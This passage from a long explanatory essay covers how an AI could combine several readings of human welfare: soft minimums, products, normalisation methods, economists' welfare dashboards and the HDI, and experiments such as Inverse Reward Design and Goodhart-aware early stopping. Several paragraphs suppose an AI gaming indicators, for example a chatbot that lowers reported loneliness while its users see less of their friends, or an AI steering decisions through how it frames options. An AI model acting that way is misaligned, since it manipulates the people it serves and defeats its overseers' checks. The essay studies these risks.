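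### Logarithms, products and a treatment for losses

Armstrong has proposed a smooth minimum as a first method for an AI whose reward has splintered. Because human values are fragile, he wants the AI to start with a deliberately over-cautious rule and replace it with a more tailored one as it learns what people prefer.

Armstrong has also suggested adding the logarithms of the candidate reward functions. In his example, developers train an AI on videos of happy humans, and two reward functions fit the data: R₁, which rewards making humans happy, and R₂, which rewards making videos of happy humans. The AI maximises log R₁ + log R₂, which Armstrong expects to produce a lot of videos but also a lot of happy humans.

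Since log R₁ + log R₂ = log(R₁ × R₂), and the logarithm increases with its input, maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising R₁ × R₂. This product is zero if either factor is zero, so no number of videos can make up for having no happy humans.

Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and that each unit adds 1 to R₁ if it goes to humans or 1,000 to R₂ if it goes to videos. An AI that maximised the sum would spend everything on videos. One that maximised the product would give 50 units to each, because the factor of 1,000 multiplies every plan's product equally. One that maximised the minimum would give about 99.9 units to humans, because the remaining 0.1 raises R₂ by as much as the 99.9 raise R₁. Changing the unit of either reward can therefore change the plan chosen under the sum or the minimum, but not under the product.

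However, the product depends on the zero point. In the running example, the three scores multiply to 280 for the education programme and 252 for better primary care, so this rule picks the education programme. If we subtract 3 from every pleasure score, the products become 70 and 126, and the rule picks primary care instead. Negative scores cause a more serious problem, because the logarithm of a negative number is undefined and two negative scores multiply to a positive number.

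One remedy is to measure every score from a baseline. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) do this in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, where doing nothing has a value of 0. They transform each objective separately, add up the results, and test their functions on small simulated tasks. One function is 1 − exp(−cx), where x is the gain or loss and c is a constant. Summing it across objectives ranks options exactly as the soft minimum does with β = c, because both rise whenever the sum of the exponentials falls. But the function never rises above 1, so increasing an already large gain adds almost nothing. Another function uses the same exponential for losses but ln(cx + 1) for gains, which has no upper limit.

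Under this second function, with c = 1 and the status quo as the zero point, a two-point loss scores −6.39 and a two-point gain only 1.10. Better primary care totals 2.48, quieter streets 1.22, the education programme 1.17 and the entertainment −4.09. The education programme therefore still counts as an improvement on the status quo, which scores 0, while the entertainment ranks below all four other options.

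### The need for a common scale

Suppose researchers add 3 to every score on the pleasure scale. The options keep the same order and the same gaps between them on that scale, so the new scores contain no new information about the options. But the education programme's lowest score rises from 4 to 7, while the lowest score for better primary care stays at 6, its satisfaction score. The worst-case choice therefore moves from better primary care (A) to the education programme (C).

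The probability-weighted rule does not have this problem, since adding 3 to every score on one reading raises every option's average by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. It needs a common unit but no common zero, while a minimum needs both. Gilboa and Schmeidler do not have to put different scales in common terms, because their model uses one utility function in every state of the world. A prize of $100 is worth the same whether the ball is red or black. When the states are readings of welfare, each has its own scale, and nobody has said how many units of friendship a pleasure score of 6 is worth.

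Several normalisation methods could supply the common scale. The table gives the five options' lowest scores under each of three methods.

| Option | Range | Variance | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0 | −1.36 | 0 |
| A: primary care | 0.40 | 0.06 | 1 |
| B: entertainment | 0 | −1.33 | −2 |
| C: education | 0 | −1.13 | −1 |
| D: quieter streets | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.5 |

All three methods select A here, and adding 3 to every pleasure score no longer affects any of them. But they rest on quite different assumptions, and each can fail in a different way.

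**Range.** This method gives the worst available option on each reading a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. It assumes that going from worst to best matters equally on every reading, so the result depends on options that nobody would choose. Suppose someone adds a drug that leaves people perfectly satisfied but feeling nothing, and it scores 0 for pleasure, 10 for satisfaction and 3 for the list of goods. The drug's lowest normalised score is 0, so the AI would not choose it. But the drug stretches the satisfaction scale, so that better primary care now has a lowest score of 0.2 and the education programme 0.4, and the AI switches to the education programme. Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that no normalisation avoids such dependence on irrelevant options, unless one reading dictates every choice or the result is wasteful.

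Powerful AI makes the problem larger, since the best available option may be extreme. A comment on *Synthesising divergent preferences* compares what a person could realistically achieve with what an unlimited agent could. The unlimited result might be eight billion times better for someone who wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible, but only 2 or 100 times better for someone whose wants are easier to satisfy. If the range for pleasure includes the unlimited result, nearly every ordinary option scores close to 0 on pleasure. Pleasure is then the lowest reading for most of them, so the worst-case rule ranks them by pleasure alone.

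**Variance.** In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend a method for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. It rescales each theory's scores to have the same variance across the options, with the aim of giving equally probable theories equal influence. One of their arguments measures a theory's influence by how far its scores are from rating all options equally, which turns out to be their standard deviation. Another treats influence as voting power, so that a small increase in any theory's probability should improve the outcome by the same amount, as measured by that theory's rescaled scores.

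They reject the range method because of cases like that of Sophie, who gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism and 1% to an absolute ban on lying. Her utilitarianism limits how good or bad an outcome can be, and its worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Under the range method, a lie is as bad for the absolutist as those ten billion lives are for the utilitarian. Sophie would therefore have to tell the truth to a murderer looking for her family, even though she thinks the ban is almost certainly false.

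The table's version of the variance method also sets the average score on each reading to 0. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention this step as a convenience because it doesn't affect an average of theories, but it has a large effect on a minimum. If a company lists its entertainment under ten brand names, the ten copies raise the average for pleasure, lower it for the list of goods and change the spread of both. The lowest score of the entertainment becomes −0.54, against −1.06 for better primary care, so the worst-case rule now picks the entertainment. The range method is unaffected, since copies change neither the best nor the worst score. This is one reason Armstrong, who thinks the gap between a perfect outcome and a terrible one is an odd thing to measure, still finds that the range method has the best formal properties.

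Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply by measuring the spread across all the choices a person might ever face, weighted by how likely each seemed before any evidence came in. Ten brand names would then make little difference. They accept that this version is much harder to use, because people seldom know where an option falls among all possible options, and offer it as a standard of correctness rather than a working procedure.

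**Gain over baseline.** The third method measures how much each reading rises or falls from the status quo. The lowest gain is positive only if every reading rises, so the worst-case rule now never leaves the status quo for an option that the unanimity rule blocks. For example, the move from (3, 9) to (5, 5) now fails because the gains are 2 and −4. The two rules combine into one procedure, in which the unanimity rule determines what the AI may do and the worst-case rule ranks the permitted options.

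Measuring from the baseline assumes that people are now doing equally well on every reading. If health and friendship stood at 2 and satisfaction at 8, this method would give no priority to the list of goods, even though the rule was chosen out of concern for the worst reading. The method also needs a unit for gains. Armstrong mentions two solutions from bargaining theory that deal with this. The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, so the choice of units does not affect the result. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution measures each gain as a fraction of the largest gain available. Both select better primary care in the running example.

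Another approach is to measure value under every reading in terms of one familiar good. The general version of the worst-case rule that Curello and Sinander study finds the sure amount of money that is as good as an uncertain option under each preference in a set, then values the option at the lowest of these amounts. An AI could similarly estimate how many extra years of good health would be as valuable as the education programme under each reading. This works only if the chosen good has some value under every reading. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed setting the value of a dollar equal for all theories, but recognised that this can give absurd answers for a theory that gives dollars little value, and suggested using a broad basket of resources instead.

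### Choosing β

We can interpret the value of β only when the scores have a unit, because if we multiplied all the scores by ten, we would have to divide β by ten to get the same decisions. Once there is a common scale, people can choose β by answering a question they are likely to understand.

If every reading is at 5 in the status quo and one then falls by L points, the soft minimum cannot exceed 5 − L + (ln n)/β, however far the others rise. When L is greater than (ln n)/β, no gain elsewhere can therefore make up for the loss. With three readings, the largest loss that can be made up for is about 4.6 points at β = 0.24 and 1.1 points at β = 1. People could choose β by deciding how large a fall in one reading they would refuse whatever they got in return. If they said two points, β would be about 0.55.

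People's past decisions might also help in choosing β. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that choices meeting their conditions determine a person's set of distributions uniquely, so in principle an observer could work out how cautious she is. The same approach could estimate β from decisions in which people accepted a loss on one reading for a gain on another. But most of those decisions come from ordinary life, where the conflicts between readings are mild. A β that fits the choice between a demanding job and more free time might be far too low for a choice about entertainment that fills most of the day. Armstrong suspects that a model of human caution would underestimate how much caution an AI needs.

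People may not need to agree on an exact value of β. In the running example, any β above 0.24 leads to better primary care, and any lower value leads to the education programme. Someone who prefers β = 0.5 and someone who prefers β = 5 would disagree about how bad the entertainment is but make the same choice. As with the limits on weights, an AI could report the value of β at which its recommendation changes.

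## What do dashboards in welfare economics offer instead of a single score?

Every formula in the last section combines several readings into one number, and someone must first choose the scales and the value of β. Economists who compare the welfare of countries face the same choice, and many avoid it by publishing a *dashboard*, a set of welfare indicators shown side by side. Readers then judge for themselves how a gain on one indicator compares with a loss on another. Other economists compute a *composite index*, which merges several indicators into one number, much as the soft minimum merges readings.

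An indicator is usually narrower than a reading. Life expectancy measures one item on a list of goods, though average life satisfaction comes close to a whole reading. A typical dashboard has a few indicators for satisfaction and feeling, and dozens for the list of goods.

### Why economists wanted more than GDP

For decades, governments have judged progress mainly by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces. Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official US national income estimates, warned Congress in 1934 that people could scarcely infer the nation's welfare from them. According to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP*, GDP is still the number governments watch most closely. In remarks printed as the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard’s indicators to life* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that GDP overlooks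 many activities that sustain life, counts deforestation and overfishing as output, and is the same whether income goes to billionaires or to the poor.

In 2008 the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead a commission on better measures of economic performance. In *Report by the Commission on the Measurement of Economic Performance*, Stiglitz, Sen and Fitoussi (2009) separate how well people live now from whether that well-being can last. On material living standards, they advise statisticians to look at households' income, consumption and wealth, and how these are distributed, instead of production. On quality of life, they ask for better measures of health, education, daily activities, political voice, social connections, the environment and insecurity. They also want statistical offices to ask people how satisfied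 they are and how they feel, and to record the answers separately. All three readings in the running example therefore have a place in their scheme.

The commission compared its approach to the instruments in a car. A driver needs to know both her speed and how much fuel is left, and a single meter that added the two would be useless to her. The commission did not reject composite indices, but asked statistical offices to publish the data others would need to build their own.

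### The OECD's dashboard

The OECD launched its well-being framework in 2011. *How's Life? 2024* (OECD, 2024), the sixth and latest edition of its main well-being report, has more than 80 indicators. They cover 11 dimensions of current well-being: income and wealth, housing, work and job quality, health, knowledge and skills, environmental quality, subjective well-being, safety, work-life balance, social connections, and civic engagement. Further indicators track the resources that future well-being depends on, grouped into natural, human, social and economic capital. This edition added measures of loneliness, household energy poverty and exposure to extreme temperatures.

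Where the data allow, the framework supplements national averages with gaps between groups such as men and women, gaps between people at the top and bottom of the distribution, and the share of people below a minimum level. It can therefore show that a country's average income is rising while a growing number of its people cannot heat their homes. The OECD picks out a smaller set of headline indicators for quick reading, but it does not combine them into a single score.

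A companion website, the Better Life Index, does add up scores, but it lets visitors choose the weights. Someone who cares most about safety may get a different ranking of countries from someone who cares most about income. The OECD avoids defending one set of weights, although it still decides which topics people can weigh and how to measure them.

### The United Nations in 2026

In May 2025 Guterres appointed a group of independent experts, including Stiglitz, to recommend a limited set of indicators that go beyond GDP. The result is the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), which the group released on 7 May 2026, according to Rajendran (2026), in *Beyond GDP*. It proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators in four parts:

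- foundational principles, meaning peace, human rights and respect for the planet
- current well-being, from household income and healthy life expectancy to life satisfaction and loneliness
- equity and inclusion, including the wealth share of the richest 1%
- sustainability and resilience, which covers the resources left for later generations.

Nearly half of the indicators come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, so many countries already collect the data. The group included only outcomes, leaving out things that only help to produce well-being, such as research and innovation. It also concedes that some wrongs, such as torture and forced disappearances, cannot be meaningfully expressed as numbers, and it wants legal commitments and monitoring for these.

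The experts agreed that governments and the public need a few headline figures as well as a dashboard, but even after long discussions they could not agree on which figures to use. They describe two possibilities. One adjusts household income per person for inequality, raising it in countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowering it in less equal ones. The other makes the same adjustment, then reduces the result whenever health, environmental quality or another dimension falls short of a benchmark. It is hard to know how large those reductions should be, because for many dimensions nobody has yet estimated how much income people would give up for an improvement.

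The proposal is now with UN member governments, which had agreed that the group's report would start negotiations among them on how to put such measures into practice. The UN web page *Briefs and reports* lists guiding questions for an "elements paper", normally an early outline of what a negotiated text might contain. The UN therefore has a detailed proposed dashboard but no agreed headline number.

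### How the Human Development Index works

The best-known composite index of welfare is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines health, education and income, each scored from 0 to 1 between a fixed minimum and maximum:

- The health score is (life expectancy − 20) / (85 − 20).
- The education score is the average of two fractions: the years of schooling that children can expect, divided by 18, and the average years that adults have completed, divided by 15.
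- The income score is [ln(income) − ln(100)] / [ln(75,000) − ln(100)], where income is national income per person in dollars adjusted for prices. The logarithms make an extra dollar count for less as a country gets richer.

The HDI is the geometric mean of the three scores, or the cube root of their product. A country with a life expectancy of 65 years, 9 expected and 6 completed years of schooling, and an income of $3,000 scores 0.692 for health, 0.45 for education and 0.514 for income. The geometric mean is 0.543, slightly below the ordinary average of 0.552.

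Until 2010 UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as an ordinary average, which lets a high score on one dimension fully make up for a low score on another. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would tie with one that scored 0.6 on all three. UNDP switched to the geometric mean because it did not regard the dimensions as perfect substitutes. Under the new formula the balanced country still scores 0.6, but the unbalanced one drops to 0.416. A 1% fall in any one score now has the same effect on the index as a 1% fall in either of the others.

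A single figure makes broad trends easy to report. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) says the world's HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The same report introduces an index of people's relationship with nature. Countries with low and very high HDIs score almost the same on it, at 0.62 and 0.61, but UNDP notes that the two groups have different strengths, which the scores alone don't show.

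### What a year of life is worth in the index

Any composite index implies a rate of exchange between its parts. Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, worked out the rates in the new HDI in a paper called *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. He asked how much extra income per person would raise a country's index by as much as one more year of life expectancy. For small changes, the formula gives

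value of a year = Y × ln(Y / Yₘᵢₙ) / (L − 20),

where Y is income per person, Yₘᵢₙ is the minimum on the income scale and L is life expectancy. In the 2010 index Yₘᵢₙ was $163. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, so the formula values a year of life there at about 50 cents. Qatar had an income of about $79,400 and a life expectancy of 76, which gives about $8,800. Ravallion reported a range from $0.51 in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries.

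At these rates, Zimbabwe could have lost a year of life expectancy and kept the same HDI if its income had grown by 0.3%. With the ordinary average and the same minimum and maximum values, a year would have been worth about a tenth of average income in either country, or $18 in Zimbabwe and $8,200 in Qatar. Switching to the geometric mean therefore cut the value of a year in Zimbabwe to about one thirty-sixth of that amount and slightly raised it in Qatar.

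The cause is the zero point. Zimbabwe's income was just above the $163 minimum, so its income score was only about 0.012, and a few extra dollars would have raised that score by a large percentage. The value of 50 cents for a year of a Zimbabwean's life followed from the choice of minimum income and a formula that favors raising the lowest score. Nobody at UNDP chose that value directly. The product of readings in the last section had the same weakness, and here it affected an index that governments and journalists take seriously.

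Ravallion also objected that the new index values schooling at many times its economic return. He thought a different formula could have limited substitution between dimensions without such extreme results, and he wanted UNDP to make its trade-offs explicit. Jeni Klugman, who directed the 2010 report, and two colleagues replied that the HDI measures people's capabilities and does not put a price on life, and that it includes income to represent everything people can do apart from being healthy and educated. This reply is somewhat persuasive if the HDI is only a way of describing countries. It does not answer the objection for an AI told to raise the HDI, because that AI would act on the index's trade-offs whatever UNDP meant by them.

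### The geometric mean as a mild soft minimum

Like the soft minimum, the geometric mean falls below the ordinary average when scores are uneven. The table shows both means for the running example.

| Option | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A: primary care | 6.33 | 6.32 | 6 |
| B: entertainment | 6 | 5.45 | 3 |
| C: education | 7 | 6.54 | 4 |
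| D: quieter streets | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The immersive entertainment scores higher than quieter streets on the ordinary average but slightly lower on the geometric mean. The education programme still ranks first, although its lead over better primary care shrinks from 0.67 to 0.23.

When scores are fairly close together, their geometric mean is approximately m − v/(2m), where m is the ordinary average and v is the variance. This matches the earlier approximation for the soft minimum when β = 1/m. The education programme has an average of 7, so its geometric mean acts like a soft minimum with β of about 0.14, which is too low to switch the choice to primary care.

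The geometric mean is stricter where welfare is low, because 1/m is then larger. It also weights each reading in proportion to one divided by its score. In the education programme, pleasure at 4 gets 2.5 times the weight of the list of goods at 10, while a soft minimum with β = 1 would give it about 400 times the weight. So the geometric mean discourages imbalance, but it can't be relied on to stop a large loss on one reading unless that reading's score gets close to zero.

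### A geometric mean for language models

At least one group has used this formula to score AI systems. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, 1,229 questions that test how well a language model's answers support a good life. Most of the work took place at Valkyrie Intelligence and Gloo, a technology company that serves churches and other faith organisations. The benchmark uses six dimensions from the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality.

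About 70% of the questions have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests and professional exams. The rest ask for advice in realistic situations, such as how to divide up retirement savings. A language model acting as an expert on each dimension grades the advice against 25 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the reader could act on it. The criteria include heavy penalties for harmful answers, but any total below zero becomes zero, so a harmful answer gets the same minimum score as one that avoids the question.

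Each dimension has three component scores: the share of correct answers, the quality of advice on that dimension's questions, and the quality of what the model says about the dimension when answering other questions. For example, if advice on savings mentions talking to one's family, the expert on relationships may grade it too. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three component scores to score each dimension, then the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores to get the overall score.

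The researchers tested 28 models, including OpenAI's o3, which came top.

| Dimension | o3 | Average of 28 models |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 88 | 81 |
| Character | 87 | 58 |
| Health | 83 | 72 |
| Relationships | 79 | 67 |
| Happiness | 68 | 65 |
| Meaning | 66 | 56 |
| Faith | 43 | 35 |
| **Overall** | **72** | **60** |

No model reached 90 on every dimension, a threshold that Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They chose the geometric mean so that a strong result in one area could not hide a weak one in another, but it did little to prevent that here. Although o3 scored 43 for faith, its geometric mean is less than two points below the ordinary average of its seven scores, which is 73. This is partly because there are so many dimensions. Halving one of seven scores lowers a geometric mean by about 9%, compared with 21% when there are only three, as in the HDI. Adding dimensions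 to an index of this kind therefore reduces the effect of a low score on any one of them.

Under the worst-case rule, the faith score alone would have determined every model's result, because all 28 models scored lowest on faith. But Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Harvard programme, treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components.

A follow-up shows how much the scores depend on how each dimension is defined. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) cut the benchmark to 807 questions and graded 20 models from late 2025 or earlier against both a general standard and a Christian one, using the same questions and the same geometric mean. The average overall score was 78 on the general standard and 61 on the Christian one. The average fell by only 5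 points for health but by 31 for faith. Two versions of Grok came top on the general standard with 85, while the Chinese model Qwen3 came top on the Christian one with 70.

These scores rate the models' answers, and nobody followed up the users to see if they became healthier or happier. The first study tested each model only once, and its judges included a model from OpenAI, which also made the winning model. Hilliard and colleagues say that research on whether judges favour related models is mixed.

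### Counting how many things go wrong

Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed another way to use several indicators without averaging them. Their method, published in 2011 in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, counts each person's deprivations. A person is deprived in an indicator if they fall below its minimum, such as a certain number of years of schooling. The method counts someone as poor if their number of deprivations reaches a second cutoff, k.

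The lowest choice of k, the *union* approach, counts a person as poor if she has at least one deprivation, while the highest, the *intersection* approach, requires her to be deprived in everything. Alkire and Foster allow any value in between. They multiply the share of people who are poor by the average share of deprivations that poor people have, so measured poverty rises when a poor person becomes deprived in something else.

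They applied the method to survey data from 2000 on Indonesian adults, using three indicators. About 30% of the sample was deprived in household spending, 17.5% in body mass and 36% in schooling.

| Deprivations needed to count as poor | Share who are poor | Share multiplied by average deprivation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (union) | 57.7% | 0.280 |
| 2 | 22.5% | 0.163 |
| 3 (intersection) | 3.9% | 0.039 |

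Depending on k, either most people in the same survey count as poor or hardly any do. A dashboard with the three separate rates would not resolve this. Those rates are consistent with between 36% and 84% of people having at least one deprivation, because they don't show whether the same people have more than one. That is why Stiglitz and colleagues asked for surveys that cover several parts of each person's life.

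An AI could treat falling readings in the same way. The unanimity rule corresponds to the union approach, since one falling reading is enough to block a change. An intersection rule would block a change only if every reading fell. With three readings, an intermediate rule could allow any change that raised at least two.

That compromise is unsafe over a series of changes. Suppose all three readings start at 5, and the AI moves to (5.1, 5.1, 1), then to (5.2, 1, 1.1) and then to (1, 1.1, 1.2). The rule allows every step because each one raises two readings slightly, even though it lowers the other a great deal. After three steps, every reading is at 1.2 or lower. Alkire and Foster avoid this problem because they compare people with fixed minimums, not with the previous state. An AI that used a cutoff between the extremes would need similar fixed minimums, or at least a limit on how far any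 reading could fall.

### Who decides when the indicators conflict?

According to the UN group, the main limitation of a dashboard is that if one indicator improves and another gets worse, nobody can tell from it whether the country is better off overall. For a government this can be an advantage. Officials see that the education programme would lower pleasure and raise the other two readings. A minister decides whether that is acceptable, explains the decision in public and can lose her job over it. A follow-up report to the commission's work, published by the OECD, recommends that each country choose its indicators through a national dialogue, so that the dashboard reflects the country's values.

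The minister still has to weigh the indicators, even if she never writes the weights down. If she chooses the education programme over better primary care, and thinks that satisfaction and the list of goods matter equally, her choice makes sense only if she gives pleasure less than half of the weight. The UN group sees this as a reason to develop headline figures too, since people can examine and dispute published weights. In its own review of methods, the group concedes that equal weights, as in the HDI, are easy to explain but essentially arbitrary.

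An AI that only advises people can stop after presenting a dashboard, but one that acts for them can't, because doing nothing is also a choice that affects each reading. It could make the changes that raise every reading and refer those the unanimity rule blocks to a person who is accountable for the decision.

This works well for a few large decisions, such as whether to start an education programme. It is harder when an AI makes thousands of small decisions a day, because the person in charge would either delay everything or approve whatever came up. She could decide whole classes of cases in advance, for example by limiting how far any reading may fall in return for gains in others. She would then be choosing something like β and using a formula again, although one she had chosen knowingly and could change.

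Referral also gives the AI some influence over the answer, because it decides which options to show, in what order, and with which forecasts. Armstrong's warning about questions whose wording determines the reply applies here, and the problem is more serious when the options are so new that nobody has experience of them. A separate team, or at least a separate system, could prepare the dashboard to reduce this risk.

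### When indicators become targets

The UN group wants governments to use its dashboard in planning, budgeting and accountability. Once jobs and money depend on an indicator, people have a reason to raise the number however they can. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. In the early 2000s, for instance, the English health service required ambulances to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and some ambulance services altered their records so that slower responses appeared to meet the target.

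A dashboard offers some protection that a single target does not. If officials neglect everything except the waiting time, another indicator may get worse and show the neglect. But that indicator has to be on the dashboard, and its data have to arrive in time. The UN group says several of its indicators currently have an average delay of two to four years. A government that changes slowly can perhaps tolerate that delay, but a fast-acting AI could do a great deal of damage before anyone saw the figures.

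Seven of the group's 31 indicators come from asking people what they think or feel, such as how satisfied they are, whether they were lonely yesterday and whether they trust others. An AI that talks with millions of people every day might shift those answers without changing much else in their lives. A companion chatbot could lower reported loneliness while its users saw less of their friends, and the dashboard has no indicator for time spent with friends. None of the rules for combining readings would reveal this. If the AI raised every measured reading by influencing answers, the unanimity rule would permit it and the lowest reading would rise.

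Figures such as homicides, low birth weights and air pollution are harder to change by persuasion than survey answers are, which is a reason to track both. Developers could also leave some indicators out of the score that the AI maximises and use them only to check its results. The check would work as long as the AI had no incentive to influence it. If the developers retrained the AI whenever the check failed, these indicators would gradually become targets too.

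## What happened when AI systems were trained to maximise the worst of several objectives?

AI researchers have been testing worst-case and soft-minimum rules on learning systems since 2017. In some of the experiments described here, the objectives were competing guesses at a single goal that a developer had not specified properly. In others, they were separate goals, such as finishing a job and not breaking anything, or the preferences of different groups of people. None of the experiments used full readings of human welfare.

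An AI loses nothing by doing badly on a wrong guess about its objective, but doing badly on one of several separate goals is always a real loss. Readings of welfare could be guesses or separate goals. If one reading is correct, the others are wrong guesses, but if true welfare is a weighted average of the readings, each of them is part of what matters.

### A robot that doubts its instructions

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a reward function as evidence of what the developer wants instead of its definition. In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. When the robot reaches lava, her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive through it.

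Their robot assumes that Alice wrote a reward function that works well in the setting she had in mind. If w stands for what she really wants and M for that setting, the probability that she writes a particular reward function r is

P(r | w, M) ∝ exp(k × the average true score, in M, of the behaviour that r produces),

where k is higher the better she is at writing reward functions. The robot then works backwards from the function she wrote to the probability of each possible w. There was no lava in M, so an Alice who hated lava and an Alice who loved it would have had no reason to write different functions. The robot therefore has no evidence about lava, and it keeps both possibilities open.

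Finally, the robot draws a sample of these guesses and picks the route that scores highest under the worst of them. Suppose each step costs one point, a direct route takes 6 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. Under three equally likely guesses, the lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The direct route scores −16, −6 or +4, which averages −6, while the detour always scores −10. A robot that maximised the average would cross the lava, because the three guesses cancel out, but a robot that plans for the worst guess takes the detour.

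Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Their cautious robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward function literally. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square during training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. This is Armstrong's splintering on a very small scale, and the robot coped by requiring both signals to be good.

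In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square as a list of 50 numbers. It still avoided lava if Alice had fitted her reward directly to those numbers. If she had first trained a classifier to label every square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The researchers also had to choose whether to find the worst guess for the route as a whole or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of swamp. One guess values lava at −10 and swamp at +10, and another reverses these values. Over the whole route, both guesses total zero, so the route looks harmless. If the robot takes the lowest value at each step, the route scores −20. The step-by-step version was much more reliable in the tests, probably because the robot had only a limited sample of guesses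 and this version didn't need any single guess to be pessimistic about everything. An AI with several readings of welfare would similarly have to decide whether to look for the lowest reading in each year or over a whole lifetime.

The developers also choose the zero point. If they set one option's score to zero under every guess, the robot follows the unanimity rule with that option as the baseline, just as it would if it measured gains from the status quo. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points, and the best was the robot's average behaviour in training. They suspect this worked because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and they expect the best choice to vary from case to case. If the reference point is the starting position, the robot tends to stay where it is when the guesses disagree strongly.

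The method also makes the robot avoid good things that are unfamiliar. In the example above, the robot would take the same detour if the strange square contained gold worth 10 points, and it would end up 14 points worse off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a pot of gold, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be the key to solving it. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a follow-up, combines cautious planning with such questions. It describes the cautious robot as looking for actions whose reward varies little from guess to guess. Low variation can't be the only criterion, since the reward for a pointless 20-step detour varies as little as the reward for the 10-step one.

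The objectives here were all guesses at one true goal, and the rewards were weighted sums of features. The method can work only if the possibilities the robot considers include something close to the true goal.

### Stopping before any candidate objective falls

Training on an imperfect objective can help at first and do harm later. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They generated thousands of small artificial environments, each with a true reward and a series of stand-ins that resembled it to varying degrees. They then trained agents on the stand-ins with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

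This happens because each reward favours a direction in which behaviour can shift, and the possible behaviours form a solid shape with flat sides, as in the theorem on hackable rewards. Training first moves the agent through this shape in the direction the stand-in reward favours. If that direction is within 90 degrees of the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. Eventually the agent reaches a side and has to slide along it, and moving in this new direction may lower the true reward.

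Karwowski and colleagues therefore suppose that the developers can put a limit θ on the angle between the stand-in and the true reward. The candidate set is then every reward within that angle, which is an infinite number of guesses at one true goal. They prove that at least one of these candidates prefers the agent's current behaviour to its next behaviour exactly when

(gain in the stand-in's score) / (size of the change in behaviour) < sin θ × (size of the stand-in reward).

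Their method stops training as soon as this condition holds. Training therefore continues only while the next step is an improvement according to every candidate, which amounts to applying the unanimity rule at each step. If the gains shrink steadily as training goes on, the stopping point also has the highest worst-case score of any point along the way, so the unanimity and worst-case rules agree on when to stop.

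Early stopping prevented the later fall in true reward in every experiment, but it also lost a lot of true reward, as the table shows. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two ways of varying the intensity of training.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff (a grid with a dangerous edge) | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
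| Branching tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% |

The losses are this large because a single candidate is enough to stop training. Karwowski and colleagues point out that almost all the candidates would still be rising just past the stopping point. If the true reward is one of those, stopping early is a mistake. In more than 80% of the experiments, the true reward would not have fallen later, so the agent gave up reward for no benefit. Among the runs with a fall, the fitted trend suggests that early stopping helped on average only if the fall was more than about a fifth of the full range of the true reward. This figure is rough because the trend explains only 23% of the variation between runs.

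Individual runs varied widely around the averages in the table. Early stopping lost no true reward in some runs, or even gained some, but lost nearly all of it in others. The losses were smaller when the angle was small. Developers with good reason to think their candidates are similar would therefore lose less true reward by being cautious than those whose candidates differ widely.

Karwowski and colleagues also worked out how to train directly for the worst case instead of stopping early. Split any behaviour into a part that lies along the stand-in's direction and a part that lies sideways to it. The lowest score that any candidate gives the behaviour is proportional to

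(part along the stand-in) − tan θ × (sideways part).

If θ is 30 degrees, tan θ is about 0.58. A behaviour with 10 units along the stand-in and 8 sideways then has a worst-case score of about 5.4, and one with 8 units along and 1 sideways scores about 7.4. Ordinary training would favour the first behaviour. Worst-case training favours the second because less of it depends on details that might be wrong in the stand-in. With this kind of training, any behaviour that small adjustments cannot improve is the best one overall. The experiments evaluated early stopping, so we can't tell from the measured losses how much reward worst-case training would give up.

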